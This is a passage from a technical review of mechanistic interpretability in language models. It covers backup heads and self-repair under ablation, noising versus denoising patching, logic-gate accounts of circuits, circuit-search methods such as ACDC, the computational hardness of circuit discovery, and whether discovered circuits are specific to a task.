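The backups are also hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activity and the same removal effect as an irrelevant part. The method therefore removes each head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and looks for heads whose removal has a larger effect the second time.

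Rushing and Nanda think the danger for circuit research is limited because researchers only have to decide which parts matter. A few parts usually matter so much more than the rest that they would stand out even if later layers repaired much of the damage. This argument holds when repair is partial, as it usually is on average, but not when repair is complete, as it nearly was for GPT-2's three name movers. It also gives little reason to expect that researchers will correctly classify parts near the cut-off.

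### Holding the other parts fixed

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that had the effect in the intact network is responsible for it, or the circuits that compensate after that layer is removed. They suggest using Halpern's work on actual causality to decide. Under his 2015 definition, a factor can be a cause if the outcome would change without it while some other facts stay as they were. The direct effect is the extreme case, in which all the other parts do.

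Freezing every other contribution exposes causes that an ordinary removal test misses. Gupta and colleagues removed enough retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL that it would have scored the wrong name higher on average if every other contribution had been frozen. Without freezing, it still scored the right name higher on average. As a group, those heads therefore pass the frozen test and fail the ordinary one, although a full application of the definition would also discard any heads not needed to reverse which name scores higher. A single head that adds 0.5 to a margin of 4 would not pass alone and would be only part of a cause.

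Freezing every other part when one is removed hides any effect the removed part has through later ones. In Chinchilla, removing an early layer did great damage, even though the early layers had almost no direct effect on the output. Halpern's definition avoids this problem by letting the investigator freeze only some of the other parts, but the investigator then has to choose which ones.

Gupta and colleagues froze the heads that had compensated most for the damage, then froze the suppressing heads as well, and let everything after them run normally. The table gives results for four of their six models. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more than before the damage.

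| Model size | Direct loss | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, freezing both groups brought the loss close to the direct loss, as expected if those heads had done nearly all the repair. In the 2.8-billion model, the loss rose to twice the direct loss. One likely reason is that the experimenters had picked backup heads whose responses helped, so freezing them left any harmful responses free to occur. The frozen outputs also affected later layers. The results are good evidence that the larger models still have working backups, but the last two columns do not measure how much the retrieval heads contributed.

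Freezing also creates unrealistic states. In the example of attention split equally between two words, an experimenter could hold the second word's weight at 0.5 while setting the first to 0. The output would fall from 1 to 0.5, which correctly credits the first word with half of it. But the weights would then add up to 0.5, a total the head can never produce. Halpern's own example also requires an unrealistic state, in which Billy's rock flies towards an unbroken bottle and doesn't hit it. A definition can use impossible states without harm, but a real network has to compute an output from combinations of values it wasn't trained on.

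The problem is smallest when everything is frozen, because the direct effect is then calculated by subtraction and no later layer processes the altered state. It is more serious with partial freezing, and it also occurs with ordinary ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zero could shrink the running total so much that the correct word's logit rose, even though the head had been supporting that word. They recommend avoiding zeros, holding the normalisation fixed, or changing only selected paths through the network.

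### Why networks repair themselves

Nobody removes a model's layers in normal use, so the ability to compensate for a missing layer seems like a waste of parameters. Dropout is the suggested cause in GPT-2, but it cannot be the cause in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout may still increase repair in models trained with it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one GPT-2 head grew as training on the names task continued. It suggests dropout as part of the cause but does not test this.

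McGrath and colleagues make the related conjecture that if training itself occasionally damages part of the network, a model that can tolerate the damage will do better, and its ability to compensate will remain after training.

Rushing and Nanda prefer their iterative inference hypothesis, which explains the compensation without treating it as a response to damage. On this hypothesis, the running total is a rough guess at the next word, and each layer refines it. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest usually does it, so the others aren't needed. If an experimenter removes that head, the job is still undone when a later head runs, and the later head does it. In support, they gave GPT-2's backup heads the running total that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to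 their input, as if the job were already done. They noted two points against the hypothesis. Some basic heads, including those that detect repeated sequences, did not seem to be repaired, and a circuit with several dependent steps is hard to spread over many layers.

Other researchers suggest that repair is a by-product of corrections that are useful in ordinary runs. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several interpretations of a word and the next removes the wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises too high in the middle of the network and then falls, and they suggest that the suppressing heads develop to correct this excess. In the two largest models, the preference is highest at the output, which would explain why they have less suppression to release. Suppression broadly rose and fell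 with the excess during training, but the researchers did not test this link by intervening.

The repair due to normalisation is probably an accident of pushing a network into strange states. That explanation fits the rest of the repair less well, because the response depends on what the experimenter removes. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads in GPT-2, chosen because removing them did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Their method ranked the known backups no better than chance after those removals, but near the top after the name movers were removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) likewise found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

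## Why corrupting parts and restoring parts find different circuits

The circuit experiments described so far mostly removed parts from a working model. An investigator can also start from a run that gives the wrong answer and put working parts back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two procedures can give very different results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treated a circuit as a set of logic gates and worked out which parts each procedure misses.

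### Clean and corrupted runs

Both procedures use two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". The run on the first prompt is the clean run, and the run on the second is the corrupted run. The investigator saves the output of every part in one run and copies some of those outputs into the other.

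- Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the corrupted parts were necessary for that answer.
- Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run. If the model now answers "Rome", the restored parts were sufficient to bring the answer back.

Noising is a removal test that replaces a part's values with values from another input. Denoising resembles a keep-only test because everything except the restored part starts out corrupted. But later parts of the network recompute their outputs from the restored value, which makes denoising easier to pass than a test that runs the circuit alone.

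Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words produces the answer. Corrupting either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because the neuron's clean value already includes the information the head copied. Restoring only the head doesn't, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring parts, or denoising, therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of parts that all the needed information passes through. Three of GPT-2's four S-inhibition heads form such a cross-section, since replacing their outputs was usually enough to switch the answer from one name to another.

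Neither procedure detects parts that behave the same way on both prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the investigator will find the parts that handle the person but not the parts that make the answer a country.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Suppose that parts A and B both feed a part C, which feeds the output. Each of A and B has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which C might combine them:

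- AND gate: C is active only if A and B both are. A network can compute this as ReLU(A + B − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
- OR gate: C is active if at least one of them is, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B).
- ADDER gate: C is the sum A + B.

Noising input A of an AND gate changes 1 AND 1 to 0 AND 1, so the output drops from 1 to 0. Noising B has the same effect, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising A changes 0 AND 0 to 1 AND 0, which is still 0, and the same is true for B, so denoising one input at a time finds neither.

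At an OR gate, the results are reversed. Noising A gives 0 OR 1, which is still 1, so noising finds neither input. Denoising A gives 1 OR 0, which is 1 and restores the answer, so denoising finds both. At an ADDER gate, each input changes the sum under either procedure.

A Shapley value would average the two effects and hide the difference between AND and OR, but noising and denoising keep them apart.

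### How removal tests build a sufficient circuit

Noising one part tests whether it is necessary. Researchers can also use noising to build circuits that they describe as sufficient, because each part they discard stays noised while they test the rest.

The best-known procedure is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works on the connections between parts:

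1. Start with the whole model and go through its connections from the output back to the input.
2. Replace the value passing along one connection with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If this moves the output further from the whole model's output by less than a threshold τ, leave the corrupted value in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, put the clean value back and keep the connection.

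The distance in step 3 is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The remaining connections have passed a keep-only test, because at the end every discarded connection carries a corrupted value and the output is still close to the original.

Suppose an OR gate has two active inputs, A and B, and the search tests A first. Corrupting A changes nothing, so the search leaves it corrupted and corrupts B too. That leaves 0 OR 0, and the answer disappears, so the search keeps B and the resulting circuit contains only B. If the search had tested B first, the circuit would have contained only A. B was not necessary in the intact model, but it became necessary once A was corrupted. When Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a tiny transformer with an OR gate, it dropped the first input it tested and kept the other.

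By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Head numbers are arbitrary, so if two heads in a layer are redundant, which one enters the circuit can depend on their numbering. Conmy and colleagues report that testing heads in increasing order worked better in one task.

Other search methods treat OR gates differently. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect while the others stay intact, so it finds neither input of an OR gate, and the circuit it returns may not be sufficient. Edge Pruning learns which connections to mask and keeps one of the inputs. Which one it keeps depends on the mask's random starting values.

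Repeated denoising reverses ACDC's procedure. The search starts with a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time, leaving it restored if the right answer does not return. The connections still corrupted at the end form the circuit, and corrupting them is enough to prevent the right answer. They are therefore jointly necessary, although the search found them by testing for sufficiency. The table shows what each procedure finds when A and B feed the output through a single gate.

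| Gate | Noise one input | Denoise one input | Kept by repeated noising | Kept by repeated denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Answer lost | No change | Both | The last one tested |
| A OR B | No change | Answer returns | The last one tested | Both |
| A + B | Answer weaker | Answer partly returns | Both | Both |

### The smallest circuit and the smallest breaking set

Chen and colleagues' main result generalises this table to a circuit with many gates. They assume that each gate feeds the output directly and that the gates' effects add up.

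- The smallest circuit that matches the model as closely as possible contains every AND input, every ADDER input and one input from each OR gate.
- The smallest set whose removal does the greatest possible damage contains every OR input, every ADDER input and one input from each AND gate.

Because the effects add up, each gate can be considered separately. A faithful circuit needs every input to an AND or ADDER gate, because leaving one out loses all of the AND gate's effect or part of the ADDER gate's. It needs only one input to an OR gate, since one keeps the gate fully active and any others only make the circuit larger. When the aim is to do damage, removing one input completely disables an AND gate. An OR gate keeps working until its last input is removed, and an ADDER gate keeps part of its effect until then.

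A model that computes (P AND Q) + (R OR S) outputs 2 when all four parts are active. The circuit {P, Q, R} also produces 2 when run alone, but removing it from the model leaves S, which keeps the output at 1. Removing {P, R, S} instead brings the output down to 0, but {P, R, S} produces only 1 when run alone.

The smallest faithful circuit is rarely unique. If a model contains ten OR gates with two inputs each, 2¹⁰ (1,024) equally small circuits match it equally well, so two research teams could publish different circuits that both pass the same keep-only test.

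Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model does as much damage as possible. This takes much less computation to check than the criterion in the GPT-2 study, which compares the circuit with the model after every possible removal, but it is weaker. The set {P, R, S} scores perfectly although it omits Q, which contributed to the output. An explanation that includes everything that contributed needs the union of the two sets.

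To find that union, Chen and colleagues modify ACDC to add the change caused by noising each connection to the change caused by denoising it. The method discards a connection only if the total is below the threshold. It keeps both inputs of an OR gate because denoising either one has an effect, and both inputs of an AND gate because noising either one has an effect. This roughly doubles the number of tests, but testing combinations of connections would require far more.

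### Gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues tested their account on GPT-2 small. The three tasks were choosing between two names, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They used ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to build circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

The researchers first classified each connection for the names task by which method found it: an AND input if only noising did, an OR input if only denoising did, and an ADDER input if both did. They then removed either one or two connections into the same part, 30 times for each part, and measured the change in the model's output. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more. For OR gates, removing one did little.

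The OR result is weak evidence because the sorting nearly guarantees it. Noising missed those connections because removing one of them made little difference. The comparison between AND and ADDER gates is more informative because the sorting did not test pairs.

The random variation between circuits also fits the theory. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between each pair of circuits. The table shows how many more connections differed on the names task with noising alone than with the combined method.

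| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EAP has the smallest differences, which is expected because it finds no OR inputs when it uses noising and so makes no arbitrary choice. However, these figures are differences between two averages, so they do not show how much variation remained under the combined method.

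Removing a circuit found by the combined method did noticeably more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. When the circuits ran alone, the combined and noising circuits matched the model about equally well on average, and the denoising circuits did worse. With EAP, however, the noising circuits were much less faithful than the combined ones. That also agrees with the theory, because a circuit with no OR inputs cannot be faithful.

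Chen and colleagues compared the gates that ACDC found with the known roles of GPT-2's heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, such as the two kinds of head that an induction head needs. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. These patterns make sense because different steps of a computation are usually all required, and copies of one step are interchangeable.

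The output appeared as an ADDER gate that combined the three name movers. This seems to conflict with the finding that removing all three lowered the model's score by only 5%. A likely explanation is that ACDC cuts connections rather than whole heads. When it corrupts a name mover's connection to the output, later heads still receive the name mover's normal signal, so they would not compensate.

### What the gate account leaves out

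Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as inputs to OR gates. The comparison works for noising, since corrupting the main head leaves the answer intact. But it fails for denoising if the backup was idle in the clean run, because copying its idle value into the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer. In the loan example, the second lender never ran the income-and-history check because the applicant had a guarantor. Copying that check's blank result into a refused application would not get it approved. Denoising can reveal redundancy, but both procedures miss a fully dormant backup when they test one part at a time.

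Gates that feed other gates cause a similar problem. In the rule "guarantor OR (income AND history)", suppose the clean case is an approved applicant who has all three and the corrupted case is a refused applicant who has none. Noising income doesn't change the decision because the guarantor remains, and denoising it doesn't either because the history is still bad. Both tests therefore miss income, even though it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gates between the tested gate and the output make the effects hard to isolate, and they exclude such cases from their analysis, but real circuits such as GPT-2's have several layers of gates.

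The sorting rule also conflicts with the paper's own account of ACDC. At an OR gate, repeated noising keeps one input and denoising keeps both. The rule correctly labels the input that only denoising finds, but it mislabels the other as an ADDER input. It mislabels one input of each AND gate in the same way. The rule is exact only for methods such as EAP that test every connection with the others intact. This makes the proportions of the gates hard to interpret. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER connections in the same model.

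Sorting also requires the noising and denoising circuits to be comparable in size. If the denoising circuit is too small, it misses ADDER inputs, which then look like AND inputs. If it is too large, ADDER inputs look like OR inputs. Chen and colleagues varied the size of the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 connections against a noising circuit of 100, got acceptable results when the sizes were about equal, and assumed equal sizes from then on. But a network with many more OR inputs than AND inputs should have a larger denoising circuit, so this assumption could cause errors.

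They concede that their circuits are mainly a theoretical contribution, since the circuits are no more faithful than existing ones. They expect the gates to be useful for controlling models. For example, a connection that one task uses can be removed for the sake of another task if the first task has another input to the same OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), by some of the same researchers, applied this idea to two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that the circuits moved during further training, even for a task the model already did well. A list of necessary parts may therefore be out of date after more training.

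### The cost of an exact answer

Searches that test one connection at a time are popular because exact searches take so much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that several natural questions about circuits are NP-hard, so no known method answers them in every case without its running time growing extremely fast with the size of the network. These questions include whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size, and whether it has a set of parts below a given size whose removal changes the output. It is also hard to find a small set of parts that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, which would show what those circuits have in common.

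Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest. For sufficient circuits, the problem is even harder when the circuit must work on every possible input instead of one known input. These are worst-case results about multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that transformers contain as a component. Trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

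Some questions remain manageable, such as whether a model's decision stays the same under every possible removal from an existing short list of suspected parts. The time needed to check this depends mainly on the length of the list. Twenty parts have about a million subsets, which is few enough to test on a small model.

An investigator can also easily find a circuit with at least one part whose removal breaks it. The whole network works and the empty one does not, so if the investigator removes parts in a fixed order, at some point removing one more part must break the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 15 tests for GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections in Conmy and colleagues' analysis. But the rest of the circuit may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, but that it runs too fast to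 be likely to solve the harder problems.

### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Its example is a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x and y, and six parts. Part a computes y. Parts b and c each compute x. Parts d and e each compute "x XOR y", which is 1 when x and y differ, and part f is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the output is y.

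| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | {a, b, c, d, e, f} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {a, b, c} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | {b, d} |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | {a} |

A circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any single part breaks it. In the circuit {a, b, c}, removing b or c alone breaks the circuit, but removing both is harmless because they cancel each other. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at {a, b, c} and keep both. Something similar can happen in GPT-2, where the negative name movers oppose the name movers.

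This failure cannot happen if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, a property called monotonicity. Testing each part once then gives a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller one that worked, it would have some part that the smaller one lacks. When the search tested that part, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit would have worked without the part, so the search would have dropped it.

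Ordinary circuit tests do not guarantee monotonicity, so a circuit that passes can fail when a part is added. Hadad and colleagues guarantee monotonicity with a stricter test. The circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region, and for every combination of values that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. A part added to the circuit takes its true value, which was among the values already tested, so the larger circuit still passes. This test applies the logical definition of sufficiency from explanations of inputs to the inside of a network.

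A program called a verifier can prove that a small network meets such a condition without trying the inputs one by one. Hadad and colleagues used one on image-recognition networks. In the experiment below, it checked each circuit across a region of inputs, with the parts outside the circuit set to zero. The ordinary search checked only sample inputs and took less than a second.

| Images | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Parts in certified circuit | Average time to certify |
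|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. Most of the ordinary circuits failed somewhere close to the inputs on which they had passed. This is good evidence that agreement on a sample can be fragile, at least in these networks. But the circuits had a few dozen parts at most, and the parts were single neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others. Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge, so nobody can yet use this method to certify a circuit in a large language model.

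The certificate also covers only sufficiency. A subset-minimal circuit contains just one input of a simple OR gate, because the other could be dropped, so proving that the circuit is minimal also proves that it omits the redundant part. To find the smallest circuits, Hadad and colleagues use a second search that looks for redundancy. It collects "blocking sets", groups of parts that make any circuit fail if they are all corrupted, and then finds the smallest set that includes at least one part from each group. This is the hitting-set duality again, and with enough blocking sets it yields a circuit of the smallest possible size. In their experiments, however, they searched only for blocking sets of up to three parts, which would miss any function that four or more parts can each perform alone.

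## Whether circuits that pass both tests describe how a task is done

Removal tests and keep-only tests measure performance on one task at a time. Suppose a model can't add without a certain circuit, and the circuit can add on its own. Most of the circuit's parts might still be needed for everything the model does, in which case listing them would explain little about addition.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose two further requirements. A circuit should be specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. It should also be consistent, using mostly the same parts from one example of the task to the next. They examined five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: adding two numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, choosing between two names, answering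 questions about the colours of objects, and answering easier and harder school science questions. They tested the circuits by removing them, so their results concern necessity and not sufficiency.

### A control for lost capacity

Li and Subramani found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate the effect of each part of the model. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the highest-scoring tenth of the parts. A task's circuit contained the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with components (whole attention heads and MLP blocks) as the parts, and once with single neurons.

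Removing any large set of parts damages a network, whatever the task. To allow for this, they also removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of parts and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 63% without a random set of parts and to 18% without the circuit, the necessity score is 0.5. A score of zero means that removing the circuit lowers accuracy no more than removing random parts does.

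| Parts | Method | Share of an example's parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The 0.56 for EAP-IG's component circuits is inflated, because part of it reflects the difference between removing most of a network's MLP blocks and removing mainly attention heads. EAP-IG's circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a random set drawn from outside the circuit had none and could not match it exactly. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than nine-tenths of EAP-IG's circuits, which left few for the random set. The neuron circuits don't have this problem, because each model has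 more than 200,000 neurons to draw from.

### Removing another task's circuit

The specificity gap in the table is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. For component circuits, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG, so removing the circuit for science questions hurt addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. With RelP, the gap averaged 5.4 points, but this came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. It was close to zero in the other three models.

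The circuits had much the same effect because they contained many of the same parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct parts across both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Someone comparing EAP-IG's circuit for addition with RelP's might conclude that they described different tasks.

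These results weaken the common inference that tasks which share components also share an algorithm. Researchers had found that most of the heads important for choosing between names in GPT-2 medium were also important for naming colours, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But addition and science questions share components too, and nobody would expect them to share an algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as many heads do when their attention isn't needed elsewhere.

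Li and Subramani accept that the reuse may be real, since a model that applies the same operations to many tasks might generalise better. If it is, a shared part can belong in a correct explanation of each task without distinguishing one task from another. The house fire in Mackie's example needed both a short circuit and flammable material. But every fire needs flammable material, so naming it wouldn't explain why this house burned.

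A component circuit can contain parts that matter mainly for its own task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in addition's circuit that were not in the other task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. But for the other five tasks, removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit damaged the remaining tasks about as much as that task, or more.

### Twenty connections against thousands

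In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran both tests on one task and got circuits of very different sizes. The task is to complete a sentence with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. The researchers compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of more than 400 nouns for things, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts a circuit could restore.

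The smallest circuits that restored 85% of the difference had 1,342 connections in GPT-2 small and 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B, with Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B in between. Yet removing the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the difference in all four models. Removing any other set of 20 that the researchers tried left at least 58%.

The two results are compatible because a removal test only has to break a computation in one place, while a keep-only test has to preserve all of it. But the 20 connections may not be specific to animacy. One of the most important carries the input words into the first MLP block, and the experiment removed it by feeding in the value from the other verb. A model that receives "flooded" in place of "inspected" would probably do badly on any task that depends on the verb. The study's controls varied which connections were missing but not the task, so they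 can't rule this out.

Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit after removing the 20 connections. The best one they found restored less than 6% of the difference. They reasonably take this as further evidence that the 20 are necessary, but a bottleneck near the input would give the same result, because later parts of the model can't make up for information that never reaches them.

The larger circuits worked on some variants of the task but not others. When the sentences were new but the possible completions stayed the same, the circuits were correct 70% to 95% of the time in three of the models, but only 33% in Qwen. When the sentences stayed the same but names replaced the common nouns, they were correct 69% to 89% of the time. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the completions, the circuits were correct only 5% to 52% of the time, although the full models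 were still correct 84% to 94% of the time. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour but not "the" circuit for animacy.

### Neurons that change with the input

Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks than component circuits. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neuron circuit. But the important neurons varied from example to example, and typically fewer than one in twenty of an example's important neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

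A circuit built from what a task's examples have in common can leave out what determines the answer, and so be useless as an explanation. Removing the neuron circuit for choosing between two names didn't change the models' accuracy. Li and Subramani studied this task in more detail using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a short list of active features. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features that recurred across the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing the features that mattered most in each particular example made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

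An alternative is to explain one input at a time. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the connections that produce a model's answer to a single question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered on average about 60% of its performance on a question. Ordinary methods did much worse. On the astronomy questions, EAP-IG, one such method, needed about a quarter of the connections before it did better than a random selection.

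Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found from a paraphrase of a question sometimes worked on the original question when the circuit found from the original did not. Their method generates several candidate circuits and keeps the best. Its success is good evidence that small, partly sufficient circuits exist for single questions, but it doesn't show that each question has only one. The need to choose among several candidates gives some reason to expect more.

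### Many circuits, one way of copying

Two different circuits can both pass a keep-only test and a removal test. For example, suppose three parts of a network compute E, P and W in the rule that admitted Greg to university, E AND (P OR W), and all three are active. The circuits {E, P} and {E, W} each give the right output alone. Removing either one makes the output wrong, because both contain E, which the rule requires.

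In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used ACDC, the step-by-step pruning method, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, running it three times per model for each of five word selections.

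These circuits passed both tests. In the four larger models, each circuit alone recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words used to find it. Removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy below 0.5%. Yet in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three runs for the same word frequency. The average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency and 0.366 between circuits from different frequencies. Word frequency had a small but reliable effect compared with the large effect of repeating the extraction with fresh sequences. A pruning search would produce such variation if the model contained OR gates.

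Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections selected for only one word frequency were specific to it. They started with the connections that the search had selected under all five frequency conditions and added those selected under only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words from that condition and by 73 points on the others, so connections that looked specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones.

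The researchers conclude that the circuits share a standard copying mechanism. Some heads mark each word with the word before it, and other heads, called induction heads, use these marks to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads belonged to the core. The researchers also took the model's internal state at the last word of a sequence of common words and inserted it while the model processed a sequence of rare words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time.

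However, the core alone isn't enough to do the task. In the largest model, it recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections selected under three or four of the five conditions recovered almost all of the remaining accuracy. So the circuits share a mechanism and a pool of partly interchangeable connections.

This evidence is limited because the researchers did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component. But their methods did detect a real difference in small networks trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, so the failure to find specialisation isn't simply due to insensitive tests. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also produced circuits that differed in their connections but worked across frequencies.

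The study also found that a common form of the keep-only test is too easy to pass. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any part that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, this raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems sufficient under this test may pass because of connections that are not part of it.

The problem of multiple explanations is worse in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number grew quickly with the size of the network. They suggest that this may not matter to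 someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but anyone who wants the one true account needs stricter criteria.

### When a part beats the whole

A circuit can also do a task better than the model it came from. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. The researchers found the following steps in Qwen3-4B:

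1. At each label, about twenty "writer" heads record which kind of sentence came before it.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads determine what kind of sentence the new one is.
3. About ninety "reader" heads find the labels whose records match and copy them.
4. Later heads and MLP blocks turn the result into a prediction.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label, which the readers tend to favour.

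Another signal, which depends mainly on whether any label has appeared twice, controls how strongly the readers respond.

No single reader head was necessary. Removing the most important one lowered the model's margin (the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one) by only 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Each reader adds a small amount to the answer, so the readers are not redundant in the way that inputs to an OR gate are. Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty and quadrupled the output of the other three, but recovered only part of the loss, so the removed heads had apparently supplied information that the other three lacked.

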